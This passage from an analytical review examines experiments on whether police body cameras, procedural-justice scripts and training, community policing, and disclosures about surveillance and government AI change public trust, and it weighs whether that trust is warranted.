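A year may also have been too short to change opinions. Zimroth wrote that people form their views of the police over long periods, often in response to events unrelated to cameras. Earlier surveys by the Vera Institute of Justice, a research group, found that New Yorkers' opinions of the police changed very little from month to month, and that bad experiences went with low confidence in the police while good experiences did little to raise it. If that pattern holds, cameras would help mainly by preventing bad encounters, and opinion would improve only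 as memories of past ones faded. Nobody can test this in New York, because the department began giving cameras to the comparison precincts as soon as each pair finished its year.

These explanations account fairly well for the lack of change in general opinion, but less well for the results among people whom officers had stopped or helped, who were best placed to notice better treatment. Those in the camera precincts gave officers slightly lower marks for fairness during stops than the comparison group did, and slightly higher marks for calls for help. These differences could be due to chance. Only about 900 people across both surveys had been stopped on foot, and some people were recalling an encounter from almost a year earlier. Even so, the top of the margin of error for each kind of encounter is below 0.3 standard deviations, so a large improvement is unlikely.

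### Public housing

The best evidence that cameras improved New York policing comes from the city's public housing, where the police department has a separate Housing Bureau. About 7% of New Yorkers live in public housing, but 27% of the city's shootings between 2010 and 2019 happened there. Officers had patrolled hallways and stairwells and arrested many people for trespassing, and residents and their visitors sued in 2010. The 2015 settlement brought the Housing Bureau under the same court monitor.

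In *Police reform in public housing contexts*, Braga, MacDonald and McCabe (2024) studied the effects of the cameras the bureau introduced in 2018. The department equipped groups of housing districts in stages, so the researchers could use records from 2015 to 2019 to compare districts that had cameras with those still waiting for them. Cameras reduced complaints, use of force and what the researchers call excessive enforcement, and the study suggests that they can also help reduce unconstitutional stops and frisks. The NYPD Monitor had given the court an earlier account of the evaluation in the *Seventeenth Report of the Independent Monitor* (2022).

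These results are more favorable than those of the precinct trial, in which arrests with force did not change, but the design is weaker because the districts were not randomly assigned. Policing was also changing quickly for other reasons. Trespass arrests fell by almost 74% citywide between 2013 and 2019. Comparing districts at the same time removes a trend they all shared, but not one that moved faster in the districts that got cameras early. The researchers' recommendation is also conditional on supervisors routinely reviewing the video.

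The researchers did not ask public housing residents what they thought of the police. These residents meet officers often and, by this evidence, officers began to treat them better. Surveying them would have been a far better test of whether cameras can build trust by improving conduct than a survey spread over 2.3 million people.

### People who had just met an officer

Other researchers have questioned people soon after an encounter with the police, and several of them found that cameras improved opinions.

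| Place | People questioned | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spokane, Washington | 249 people who had met an officer with a camera | Not randomized: those who noticed the camera against those who did not | Those who noticed rated their treatment as fairer |
| Arlington, Texas | People who had recently met an officer | Randomized | No difference |
| Anaheim, California | People who had recently met an officer | Randomized | More satisfied with a camera, and most satisfied with a camera and a respectful script |
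| Eskişehir, Turkey | Drivers, immediately after a traffic stop | Not randomized | Better views of the stop, the officers and the police in general |
| Uruguay | Drivers who had received a ticket | Randomized | Better views on most measures |

The Spokane police department gave cameras to 80 randomly chosen patrol officers, about half the patrol force. White, Todak and Gaub (2017), in *Assessing citizen perceptions of body-worn cameras after encounters with police*, then telephoned people those officers had recorded one to three weeks earlier. Only 28% had noticed the camera, and Spokane did not require officers to mention it. On a fairness scale from 4 to 16, those who had noticed the camera gave an average rating of 13.4, and the others gave 12.3.

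The random assignment of officers does not help here, because the researchers did not interview people who had met officers without cameras. They had planned to, but the department could not spare the resources. Instead, they compared people who had noticed the officer's camera with people who had not, and those two groups probably had different kinds of encounter. Someone in a calm conversation may be more likely to notice a camera than someone in a violent argument, and an officer who mentions the camera may be more courteous in general. White and colleagues had no information about the type of call or the officer, so they could not adjust for either, and they advise caution about the result.

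The police were less cautious. Before the full study appeared, the Spokane Police Department's *Citizen Survey on Body Cameras in Spokane Produces Positive Results* (April 2016) announced that 82.6% of respondents thought the officer had acted professionally. All of those officers wore cameras, so the figure cannot show whether cameras made a difference. Even among respondents who had not noticed a camera, the share was 81.3%.

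Researchers in Arlington made the comparison missing in Spokane by randomly assigning cameras to officers and questioning people who had met officers with or without them. Both groups of people gave similar answers about the officers' professionalism, the legitimacy of the police and their own satisfaction. Yet complaints against the officers with cameras fell by 38%, according to the National Policing Institute (2019), a research organization. This second randomized trial therefore found the same pattern as New York's, with fewer complaints but unchanged opinions, this time among people who had recently met an officer.

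The two studies of traffic stops found the opposite. In Eskişehir, drivers interviewed in person straight after a stop thought better of the stop and of the police in general if the officer had worn a camera. *Using Wearable Technology to Increase Police Legitimacy in Uruguay* (2019) reports a crossover trial, which compares the same units with and without cameras. Drivers who got a ticket from officers with cameras were more satisfied and rated the police higher on fair procedure, fair outcomes and effectiveness. Only their view of whether the police acted lawfully stayed the same. The effects were medium to large.

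Weak methods cannot explain all of the positive results, since the randomized trials in Uruguay and Anaheim also found improvements. Timing explains some of the difference from New York, where people might be describing an event from eleven months earlier, but it does not explain the result in Arlington. The setting probably matters as well. A traffic stop is short and follows a routine, and the driver faces the officer at close range. Every driver in Uruguay had received a ticket, so the comparison was between similar events. But some drivers may have been reluctant to criticize the police at the roadside.

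Effects are also easier to detect in studies of encounters than in a survey of residents like New York's. If noticing a camera caused the whole gap in ratings found in Spokane, about a third of a standard deviation, and 28% of people noticed, the average gain among everyone who met an officer with a camera would be about 0.09 standard deviations. In New York, at most 37% of residents had any contact with the police in a year, and fewer than half of the local officers had cameras, so the average gain across a precinct would be about 0.015, or about 0.05 if everyone had noticed the camera. The New York researchers calculated that their survey had a good chance of detecting effects of between 0.035 and 0.139, depending on the question. Cameras could therefore improve many encounters without measurably changing a city's opinion of its police.

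Whether that improvement would be warranted depends on what people were responding to. White and colleagues suggest that someone who sees a camera may take it as a show of good faith by the police. But the camera may also make the officer more polite, in which case people are responding to better treatment. In Los Angeles, observers who watched police encounters before and after the introduction of cameras saw significantly more fair and respectful behavior from officers who wore them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could score officers' conduct from the footage and check whether people's ratings depend on that conduct or only on seeing the camera.

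In the Anaheim trial, people often misremembered whether the officer had worn a camera, according to *How Body Cameras Affect Community Members' Perceptions of Police* (2017), a summary of the Urban Institute's study by the Justice Roundtable, an advocacy coalition. People were more satisfied when the officer had worn a camera, but respectful treatment was associated with a larger gain. Officers who wore a camera and followed a script for treating people fairly received the highest ratings.

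## Procedural justice trials in Queensland, Scotland and three American cities

The script that officers followed in Anaheim's camera trial applied procedural justice theory, developed mainly by the American social psychologist Tom Tyler. Tyler argues that people judge an authority more by how it treats them than by what it decides. If so, an operator can earn trust even from people who are disappointed by its decisions. Since about 2010, researchers have tested the theory by choosing officers at random and changing how they deal with the public.

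### Tyler's causal chain

The theory starts from the idea that people who deal with someone in power look for signs of how that person regards them and the group they belong to. Courtesy and a chance to speak tell them that they count. MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, set out what should follow:

1. An officer treats someone with respect, listens, and explains what is happening. The person judges the encounter fair, trusts that officer and does as the officer asks.
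2. The judgment spreads from the officer to the police in general, so the person trusts them more and thinks them legitimate.
3. People who think the police legitimate report crimes, help with investigations and obey the law when no officer is watching.

Police forces have a practical interest in the last step, because officers without public support have to rely on force or the threat of it. The theory also holds that people obey more dependably when they see the authorities as legitimate than when they only fear punishment.

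Until the trials, most of the evidence came from surveys that asked people how officers had treated them and what they thought of the police, and the two answers were correlated. But someone who already respects the police may remember an ordinary stop as courteous, which would produce the same correlation. To test whether treatment affects opinion, researchers had to change how officers treated people and see whether opinions changed.

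### A script in Queensland

The first large test covered more than 20,000 random breath tests of drivers in Queensland, Australia. In about half of them, officers followed their usual routine, which took about 30 seconds on average. They waved drivers into a marked area, asked them to blow into the breathalyzer, and let them go if the result was negative.

In the other half, officers followed a script. They greeted the driver, explained how the operation worked and invited questions. They thanked the driver for something, such as wearing a seat belt, and handed over a community newsletter. Inviting questions gave drivers a voice, explaining the random testing conveyed neutrality, and the greeting and thanks conveyed respect.

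Drivers who heard the script were more satisfied with the encounter and thought the police were fairer. They also reported more respect for the police, more trust and confidence in them, and more willingness to follow their directions. Each step from perceived fairness to compliance therefore appears to have improved, although compliance was measured only by what drivers said they would do.

The setting was very favorable. A 30-second encounter with no conversation leaves a lot of room for improvement, random testing gives drivers little reason to feel singled out, and those who pass go home without a penalty. Fair treatment therefore never had to make up for a bad outcome, which is when Tyler's theory is most useful to an authority.

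### The same idea in Scotland

MacQueen and Bradford tried to reproduce the result during Police Scotland's road safety campaign in December 2013 and January 2014. They matched road policing units in pairs and randomly chose one unit from each pair to use the new approach. At first every unit worked as usual and gave drivers a questionnaire. Midway through the campaign, the chosen units were to add a set of key messages to their stops and give each driver a leaflet. Scottish stops already involved much conversation, so the officers got prompts instead of a word-for-word script.

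Drivers' trust in the officers who stopped them, and their satisfaction with those officers' conduct, improved over the campaign in the comparison units but not in the units using the new approach. General trust in the police and police legitimacy did not change significantly. The new approach clearly did not help, though any harm it did was small.

*Where did it all go wrong?* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2017) reports nine group interviews with 55 officers, held between January and May 2015 to explain results of the Scottish trial that the questionnaire data could not account for. The interviews showed that the trial had not been carried out as designed. The researchers' written briefing lost detail as it passed from inspectors to sergeants to constables. In nine of the ten units, officers remembered three orders: hand out the questionnaire, hand out the leaflet, and use the prompt card as a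 script. Officers in the tenth unit did not remember the card.

Many officers took the card as an insult. Some thought senior managers had ordered the study because of complaints, and a long-serving constable asked who these people were to tell officers how to speak. One officer looked at the script and said, "I'm not doing that." Another gave up after a week of drivers laughing. Others tried it and felt they sounded "robotic and patronising", especially when thanking people for wearing a seat belt.

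The trial also came at a bad time, because Scotland had merged eight regional police forces into one in April 2013. Officers said the new force counted tickets but gave no credit for warnings. Many resented the changes and saw the trial as another one.

Officers' refusal to follow the script explains why the Scottish trial produced no gain, but not why it produced a loss. If they had only ignored the instructions, their ratings should have improved along with everyone else's. MacQueen and Bradford suggest that the order itself soured the officers, who then became slightly less patient or talkative with drivers. The leaflet is a less likely cause. Of the 174 drivers who returned forms from these units after the change, 154 remembered the leaflet, and 89% of them thought the officer was doing the right thing, compared with 60% of the 20 who didn't remember it. Those 20 may just have had worse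 encounters and paid less attention to the leaflet.

Another possibility is that officers in the comparison units were on their best behavior because they suspected that the questionnaire was checking on them. MacQueen and Bradford raise this possibility, but they did not interview those officers. If so, outside scrutiny caused the improvement in the comparison units.

The Scottish trial is weak evidence on whether fair treatment builds trust, because few drivers received the intended treatment. It is better evidence on whether managers can produce fair treatment by sending out a checklist, which is the question for a police chief who wants more trust by next year.

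### Forty hours of training

In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), Weisburd, Telep and colleagues gave officers far more training than a card provides. They also measured officers' conduct directly, so their trial can show whether training changed that conduct and whether the change affected public opinion of the police.

The American trial took place in Tucson, Arizona; Cambridge, Massachusetts; and Houston, Texas. In each city, researchers picked 40 crime hot spots, which were residential blocks with a lot of reported crime, and randomly assigned 20 to officers trained in procedural justice and 20 to officers without that training. The trial ran for nine months in each city, starting with Tucson in July 2017 and ending with Houston in July 2020.

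Only 28 officers took part. The researchers paired officers with similar backgrounds and randomly sent one of each pair to 40 hours of training that covered the four elements of procedural justice and the history behind distrust of the police. These officers acted out encounters and practiced applying the ideas to people with behavioral health problems and to patrol in hot spots. About three months later they had a one-hour refresher. The other officers got half a day of training on hot spot tactics and record keeping.

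Observers then rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions without knowing which officers had taken the course. Interviewers went door to door before and after the nine months and spoke to about seven residents on each block. The table gives the main results as differences between the trained officers, or their blocks, and the others.

| What the researchers measured | Source | Difference with training |
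|---|---|---|
| Overall fairness of officers' conduct | Observers | *d* = 0.39 |
| Disrespect by officers | Observers | *d* = −0.51 |
| Arrests by participating officers | Police records | Down more than 60% |
| Residents' belief that police harass or mistreat people on the block | Survey | *d* = −0.47 |
| Residents' belief that police there use too much force | Survey | *d* = −0.34 |
| Residents' view of how fairly police treat people | Survey | *d* = 0.10, not significant |
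| Legitimacy of the police on the block | Survey | *d* = −0.11, not significant |
| Legitimacy of the police in the city | Survey | *d* = 0.11, not significant |
| Recorded crime during the trial | Police records | Down 14% |

The training clearly changed how officers behaved in front of observers. They gave people more of a chance to speak (*d* = 0.39) and were more neutral (0.22) and more respectful (0.27). Trustworthy motives, the fourth element, improved by less (0.16), and that difference could be due to chance. Officers may have applied the training more when they were observed, but arrests also fell by more than 60%, and the arrest records cover every shift, observed or not. With only 14 trained officers, that percentage could easily be quite different in another department.

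Residents' average rating for harassment fell by about 0.06 on a four-point scale on the blocks with trained officers and rose by about 0.08 on the other blocks. These changes are small. The *d* of −0.47 looks large because it compares averages for whole blocks, which vary much less than individual answers do. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the expected direction and so make significance easier to reach. In a two-tailed test, the result for harassment would still be significant, but the result for excessive force would narrowly miss significance (*p* = 0.064).

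Because of the pandemic, interviewers in Houston had to survey residents by telephone in the second round, and they reached only 109 people, compared with 277 in the first. The general pattern was the same when the researchers left Houston out.

### Where the chain breaks

Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their results do not support Tyler's model, because police conduct improved and legitimacy did not. However, residents' view of how fairly the police treated people, which the survey measured with 12 questions, also hardly changed. In Tyler's model, legitimacy rises because people feel that the police treat them fairly. If that feeling didn't change on these blocks, the trial did not test whether it raises legitimacy, and that part of the model could still be correct. The trial shows that fairer conduct by a few officers did not make a neighborhood feel more fairly treated.

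The three results that showed no change each have a margin of error of about 0.36 in *d* in either direction, so the trial can't exclude a moderate improvement on that measure. On the four-point scale, however, the figures allow only a small gain of at most about 0.15 points.

The researchers suggest that opinion might lag behind police conduct because untrained officers still answered emergency calls on the same blocks. They estimate that participating officers accounted for only 49% of all police time at the trained blocks in Tucson, 51% in Cambridge and 61% in Houston. Most of a resident's experience of the police could therefore have come from officers who had never taken the course, and one rude officer may affect opinion more than several polite ones.

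That caveat matters, but it isn't enough on its own to support the chain. If the trained officers did half the policing and their influence grew in proportion to their share, full coverage would roughly double the estimates. The 0.10 would become 0.20, which is still a small effect, and the result for legitimacy on the block would become −0.22, which is in the wrong direction. The untrained officers would also have diluted the results for harassment and force, yet those results still changed.

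A better explanation may be that residents can see for themselves whether officers harass people on their block, while their view of whether the police are a legitimate authority draws on a lifetime of experience, family stories and national news. Nine months of better patrols by a handful of officers add little to that. Jacovi and Miller's advice to name the behavior that someone trusts an operator to keep up is useful here, because the broad question about legitimacy did not pick up a narrower gain in trust. Residents came to expect less harassment from the police on their block, and observers had recorded less disrespect, so this small piece of trust was probably warranted.

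Recorded crime, the last step in the chain, fell by 14% during the trial even though the middle steps did not change. In the following six months the relative fall was 10%, which was not significant, and calls from the public did not fall significantly in either period. Fewer arrests also mean fewer crime reports, which could account for part of the drop, although crime fell by more than the average in Cambridge, where officers already made few arrests. If the drop was real, something other than the middle steps caused it.

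Studies in which people only read about the police support Tyler's theory much more strongly than the field trials do. In one experiment with about 300 people, *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, participants who read about fair treatment by the police rated their trust at 3.70 on average, compared with 3.01 for those who read about unfair treatment. Legitimacy ratings were 3.28 and 2.80. But that study compared good policing with bad, whereas the field trials compared trained officers with ordinary ones. Ordinary policing is usually somewhere in between, so the difference in treatment was much smaller in the trials. Every participant in a reading study also learns about the treatment, while many people living on a hot spot block never speak to the officer who patrols it.

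### Friendly visits in New Haven

Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand (2019), in *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy*, sent police officers to people's homes in New Haven, Connecticut. They first invited 49,757 registered voters to take a survey that appeared unrelated to the police. The 2,013 people who completed it lived in 1,852 households, and the researchers randomly chose half of those households for a visit.

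Uniformed officers arrived unannounced and said right away that nobody was in trouble. They talked for about ten minutes, asked for views on policing and the neighborhood, and left a business card with a cell phone number written on it. They found 412 of the 1,007 people they were looking for. Follow-up surveys went out after three days and again after 21, still as part of a general study of local opinion.

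Three days after a visit, people's attitudes toward the police were about 7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 that combined legitimacy, confidence in police performance, willingness to cooperate and willingness to comply. This gain was larger than the 5-point gap between white and Black respondents before the visits. Black respondents gained about 11 points and white respondents about 6, and the people with the worst opinion of the police beforehand gained the most. Attitudes were still significantly better after 21 days, when the study ended.

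A police department would see a smaller gain, because many people don't answer the door. Officers reached about 41% of the people they tried to visit, so the gain across that whole group is roughly 3 points. The sample also includes only the 4% of voters who answered a letter about a survey, and they may be easier to win over than their neighbors.

The gain in trust may not have been warranted. The visits showed people that at least one local officer was courteous and willing to take a call. They gave no information about stops, searches or force, and nothing in the study changed how officers went about those. A department with a serious misconduct problem could send polite officers to the door as easily as a good one could, so a pleasant ten-minute visit, like a published policy, is weak evidence and should not shift a careful resident's estimate very far. Some residents may have started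 out too pessimistic, so part of the gain may have been a correction, but others presumably had reasons for their low opinion of the police.

The visits also slightly reduced support for body cameras, which 95% of respondents had favored at the start. The drop was no longer detectable at 21 days. This minor result is what one would expect if people who feel better about the police see less need to check on them. The announcement from MIT Sloan (2019), the business school where Rand worked, included a warning that community policing would not end police brutality or make up for a lack of accountability.

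### Community policing in six countries

New Haven's visits were one form of community policing, which aims to build trust through regular contact and joint work on local problems. Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police*, tested larger programs covering about 9 million people in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. The police held town halls or talked with residents in small groups, and in some places set up hotlines, neighborhood watch groups or more patrols. Researchers assigned areas at random, published their analysis plan in advance, and interviewed 18,382 residents at the end.

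Trust, cooperation and safety did not improve significantly in any of the six places. Across all six, residents' opinion of the police rose by 0.05 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and an increase of much more than 0.1 is unlikely. The rate of police abuse didn't change.

The police held more than 800 meetings in the Philippines alone, and meetings in Uganda drew an average of 51 people. But foot patrols did not increase significantly, and officers often did nothing about the problems residents raised. In Pakistan the police followed up on fewer than a quarter of the problems the forums selected, partly because the law kept them from acting on many complaints, such as those about harassment or domestic abuse. One officer said of the station chief that "he ignores them and gives us other tasks to do." Officers in Pakistan also changed posts about every month, so residents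 could hardly get to know them.

These trials test community input as well as friendliness, because residents at the meetings were invited to say what the police should work on. When little came of it, trust did not change, which is evidence against the fear that a hearing alone is enough to win people over. However, residents in Liberia and Pakistan did think much better of the police's *intentions*, by 0.76 and 1.32 standard deviations. It is hard to attribute the Pakistan result to the forums, since only 5% of residents there had heard of any meetings between police and residents. In Liberia, 41% had, so it is more plausible that people thought better of the police for showing up.

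MacQueen and Bradford mention research suggesting that people in some developing countries care more about whether the police are effective than whether they are polite. That would help explain the difference from New Haven, as would the length of the studies. The six programs ran for six to 17 months, long enough for residents to notice that nobody had fixed anything, while the New Haven study ended after three weeks.

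### Officers who say why they have come

The psychologist Kyle Dobson and his colleague Andrea Dittmann spent more than 500 hours riding along with police, then asked officers and the people they had spoken to how their encounters had gone. Dobson describes an "illusion of trust" in which officers believed they had won people over, while those people often felt threatened and had smiled and nodded as one does with a boss. The few officers who did much better tended to begin by saying what they wanted and that nobody was under arrest. Dobson and Dittmann called this a transparency statement, and it is the smallest disclosure studied in any of these trials.

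The researchers then tested it with police officers at the University of Texas at Austin, in an experiment they published in 2025 with David Yeager. *How the Right Words Could Improve Policing*, a university magazine article (Reshanov, 2023), reports that 232 adults took part on and around the campus. They knew they would talk to people for a study of natural language, but not that those people would be police officers. In one group, the officer greeted them, asked how it was going and then, according to slides on the National Academies website, said, "Can I talk to you for a minute?" In the other group, the officer added a sentence about walking around to get to know the community.

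People who heard the extra sentence gave longer answers and reported less nervousness and hostility in a survey afterward. Wrist sensors picked up fewer signs of stress by the end of the conversation. Dobson reports that 40% of this group felt little threat, compared with 29% of the others, and 55% expected the police to care about their well-being, compared with 46%. If the two groups were equal in size and these are simple percentages, chance could produce gaps this large. The case for an effect depends on agreement among the survey, the sensors and the recorded speech.

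Dobson also estimates that 1.8 million more Americans a year could have a trusting encounter with the police if every officer did this. The estimate applies a nine-percentage-point increase to the 20 million people whom officers approach each year. It assumes that the effect would be the same in a traffic stop as it was among the campus volunteers in Austin, who did not face a ticket. At the time of Reshanov's article, Dobson was still planning to test the statement as part of police training.

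O'Neill thought people place trust well when they can check a specific claim, and someone who hears an officer say "I'm not trying to arrest you" finds out within minutes whether it was true. In online experiments, Dobson and Dittmann found that the statement had the most effect when the speaker had power over the listener and when it removed the threat of arrest, while friendliness alone had less. This suggests that people were responding to what the officer told them and not just to a pleasant tone.

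But people also disclosed more after hearing the statement, and telling a police officer more than they meant to can harm them. Dobson insists that the statement works only if the officer is sincere and that an insincere officer can ruin a reputation. In the first minute, though, listeners can't tell whether the officer is sincere, and an officer seeking a confession could say the same words. The experiment included no insincere officers, so it can't show whether people's trust was warranted, meaning that they would have trusted a dishonest officer less.

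### Contentment without fair outcomes

MacCoun (2005) calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of procedural justice research. Many studies since the 1970s have found that people care a great deal about process, even when the result goes against them. Fair process therefore helps a judge who rules against someone for sound reasons, but it can help an authority with bad reasons in the same way.

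How worrying that is depends on why people care about process. Tyler's own research suggests that they value a hearing largely as a sign of respect and standing. This leaves them open to manipulation, because an authority can show them that respect without changing its decision. If they valued hearings only for making correct decisions more likely, they would lose interest in hearings that never changed anything.

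Suppose police ticket 100 drivers, 30 of them wrongly. Of those 30, 20 contest their tickets when the officer is brusque, but only 8 do when the officer is courteous and explains everything. Courtesy then cuts complaints by more than half and raises satisfaction, but the police have wronged just as many drivers and are less likely to find out. The added trust is unwarranted, because it comes from courtesy and would not fall if police issued more wrong tickets.

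Tyler's side replies that people are right to treat process as evidence. A single outcome depends on the facts of the case and on luck, and most people can't tell whether it was correct. How an authority makes decisions is more lasting, and it shows how the authority sees the people it deals with. Defenders of the theory can add that MacCoun's manipulator only imitates procedural justice, because the definition includes neutrality and trustworthy motives, which a sham hearing lacks.

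The reply holds where manner and substance change together, as they did in Tucson, Cambridge and Houston. Training there made officers more polite and also reduced their arrests, and residents' reports of harassment changed with the officers' conduct. The reply is weaker for a visit in New Haven, where residents saw only the officer's manner. The point about sham hearings is true as a definition but doesn't help the person in the room, who sees only the performance. The only evidence that people eventually see through a performance comes from the six-country trials, where the police put little effort into performing.

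*Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012), an article in the Wake Forest Law Review, distinguishes a justice system's reputation for legitimacy, which comes from fair procedure, from its reputation for moral credibility, which comes from just results. The article recommends pursuing both, and putting moral credibility first in the uncommon cases where a system can have only one. These trials can't show how uncommon those cases are, because none of them varied process and outcome separately. Researchers would have to compare people who got a courteous but wrong decision with people who got a brusque but right one, and police are unlikely to make wrong decisions deliberately for a study.

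## Experiments that tell people about surveillance and government AI

Many residents in the police trials never came across the cameras or the trained officers whose effect researchers wanted to measure. Survey experiments avoid that problem. Researchers write a short description of a technology or a decision, called a vignette, show it to randomly chosen respondents, and ask everyone the same questions about the operator.

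### News about license plate readers

In an experiment published in 2018, researchers surveyed 405 people about the police and showed a randomly chosen group brief mentions of what license plate readers do. Most respondents had not known that police used the readers. Those who saw the mentions trusted the police significantly less than the control group, and they also seemed less likely to agree strongly with other favorable statements about officers. If the two groups were of similar size, the drop in trust had to be at least about 0.2 standard deviations to be significant, which is a large effect for such brief mentions.

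The researchers warned that the readers could harm relations with the public if police adopt them without enough transparency or community support. But mentioning the readers to respondents was itself a small act of transparency, and it lowered trust, so a police chief could as easily conclude that it is better to keep quiet. *AI4Citizens Transparency in Action Recommendations* (2026), from UNICRI, a United Nations institute that studies crime and justice, gives the opposite advice. It urges agencies to volunteer information about their AI systems early, arguing that waiting for the public to discover them is likely to backfire. That may be right, but the 2018 study didn't test it, because respondents heard about the readers from a questionnaire. A test would compare people who hear about a system from the police with people who hear about it from a newspaper.

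Less trust can be a reasonable response to this news. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 90% chance that local officers treat people properly in person, and then learns that officers can also look up where her car has been. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that they use those records properly, and treats the two as independent, the chance that they do both is 72%. She trusts the police less without thinking worse of any officer, because she now relies on them for more. She may also hold it against the department that she had to learn about the readers from a survey.

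Respondents could also have had poor reasons for losing trust. Careful and careless police forces both buy plate readers, so knowing that the local force has them gives a resident little evidence of how careful it is. The mentions gave no rules, search records or findings of misuse, so respondents would presumably have reacted the same way to a force that guarded its data well. Because the trust question followed a mention of tracking, people may have answered it while thinking about being watched. The sample also started with high trust in the police, which left more room to fall than to rise.

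Plate readers seem to make people uneasy outside this experiment too. In a community survey by Florida State University, respondents broadly supported police technology but liked plate readers least, and many had not known that police used them. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) describes a similar reaction in a citizens' panel to another unfamiliar technology, which uses fiber-optic cables to pick up vibrations. A facilitator noticed that a presentation on surveillance uses seemed to increase the panelists' worries about privacy, but the panelists rarely made surveillance a research priority.

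People might dislike what they learn and still value the right to learn it. *Latent transparency and trust in government* tested this by telling US adults about either the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, or open government data. This information did not raise trust in government agencies and may have lowered it slightly. Dutch experiments reported in *Transparency and trust* led to openness being described as a "hygiene factor", meaning that its presence adds no trust, but people who are disappointed by how open an organization is may trust it less.

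### Openness about counter-terrorism

The British government's Prevent program tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. Teachers, health workers, relatives and others can refer someone they are worried about, and officials decide whether to investigate and offer support. Critics have accused the program of singling out Muslims and spying on them. Officials have responded with websites that explain how it works, partly to encourage referrals. In *Transparent Communication in Counter-Terrorism Policy*, Clubb, Davies and Kobayashi (2024) tested this kind of openness in two online experiments that the polling firm YouGov ran in February 2022.

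The first experiment had 1,261 respondents. The control group read one sentence about the aim of Prevent. The others also read text from official websites about who runs the program, who can make referrals, and what support people get, such as mentoring, sport or help with housing. The extra text lowered trust in Britain's terrorism prevention work to an average of 4.02, compared with 4.28 in the control group, a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. Clubb and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that it had no effect on trust. The text also made people less willing to refer a friend or relative (4.88 versus 5.20) and less supportive of spending money on Prevent. General support for the program barely differed between the groups. The websites may therefore be discouraging referrals, which they are meant to encourage.

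Clubb and colleagues draw an explanation from earlier research. Some policies make people weigh things they would rather not trade against each other, such as lives and money, and more detail makes the tradeoff harder to ignore. With Prevent, people may have to weigh safety against civil liberties. The experiment did not test this, and a more mundane explanation fits as well. Someone who knows only that Prevent stops people from becoming terrorists can imagine any program they find convincing, and a list that includes sport and housing advice may look feeble by comparison. If so, the extra text corrected an overly generous guess about the program's competence. People who want tougher measures could then give the same low score as people who worry about civil liberties, and researchers can't tell the two groups apart from a single question about trust.

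The second experiment, with 2,426 respondents, tested disclosure of a decision instead of a policy. Three groups read a mock press release about a teenager who was referred to Prevent after someone overheard him make remarks that sounded like Islamist extremism. Officials investigated and dropped the case. One group read only this account. Another also read the reasons: the boy had no extremist history, he was under pressure at home, and the remark had been taken out of context. The third read about the procedure, including which assessments the officer had completed and whom he had spoken to. The control group read only a description of Prevent. The table gives each group's difference from the control group.

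| What respondents read | Trust in terrorism prevention work | Agreement with Prevent's decisions | Willingness to protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | +0.13, not significant | −0.27 | −0.28 |
| Decision and reasons | +0.20 | +0.12 | −0.54 |
| Decision and procedure | +0.02, not significant | −0.05, not significant | −0.39 |

Giving reasons did best on all three measures, and Clubb and colleagues recommend it. The gain in trust is about 0.14 standard deviations, and it is significant only against people who had read nothing about the case. Against the group that read the bare decision, the gain is 0.07 points, smaller than its margin of error. The evidence is much stronger that reasons increase agreement with Prevent's decisions, where the two groups differ by 0.39.

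The press release also gave good reasons. People afraid of terrorism could see that the boy was harmless, and people afraid of overreach could see that officials had let him go. Reasons that exposed a careless referral might justifiably have lowered trust. Clubb and colleagues also point out that the control group never read about a suspected Islamist, and that much of the argument over Prevent concerns British Muslims' trust, while the study's respondents came from the general population.

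### Promised safeguards for government AI

Governments that use AI must also decide what to tell people, and many have chosen to describe their safeguards. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest interviewed Belgian officials, who were generally optimistic that a well-designed project would win trust. The campaign groups they interviewed drew conclusions about government AI in general from past scandals, rather than judging each project separately.

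Two survey experiments tested the officials' view. All respondents read that the federal government was using AI to spot damaged roads, choose which tax returns to inspect for fraud, and track crowds at events through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy. Different groups then read about different safeguards. For example, the government would hire independent data lawyers, make every decision fully explainable, or record every attempt to look at the data on a blockchain, a tamper-proof digital ledger. Other safeguards had civil servants check the computer's results before anyone acted on them, or study each project for discrimination.

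None of this made much difference. Messages about fairness and technical robustness showed a hint of a positive effect, but Kleizen and colleagues did not think it was reliable. People's existing attitudes predicted their answers far better, and those who worried about privacy consistently trusted the projects less. One respondent wrote that the authorities had withheld benefits because a computer had switched a date between the respondent and their mother. An experience like that will probably, and reasonably, outweigh a paragraph about data lawyers.

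Kleizen and colleagues take the result as a warning against expecting better design to raise trust quickly. It is also the result we would expect from sensible respondents. The safeguards were the government's promises about itself, and such promises, like a published policy, should barely change a reader's estimate of how reliable the government is. So small a change would be hard to detect in a survey experiment. The respondents may have reasoned this way, or they may have skimmed the text and answered from habit, and the averages would look the same in either case.

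Transparency appears to raise trust much more when researchers tell respondents that an organization is transparent. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) described AI companies that varied in benevolence, standards, data quality, reliability and transparency. Transparency and benevolence raised trust the most. But respondents had no reason to doubt a vignette that said a company explained its technology clearly, while a real company has to make that claim about itself.

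### Which features of an operator matter to people

A well-designed vignette experiment can test whether something that ought to affect trust does. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, asked 4,200 people about police uses of AI. They varied whether a local sheriff or the FBI used the AI, whether it predicted crime among the public or looked for misconduct by officers, and whether the agency had the resources and expertise to run it.

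People clearly preferred local to national use of the AI. Whether it watched the public or the police mattered less, and the response depended on people's politics. The agency's capacity to run the system made no difference.

The most troubling result of these experiments is that trust did not fall when the agency was less capable, because an agency without trained staff is more likely to misread a match or leave an error uncorrected. Schiff and colleagues came close to running Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust, though only with written descriptions of agencies. Perhaps respondents assumed that any agency allowed to use AI must be competent, or perhaps they didn't notice a sentence about resources. The preference for a sheriff is easier to defend, since residents can complain to a local office and vote out an elected sheriff, but being local does not make an agency good at using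 AI.

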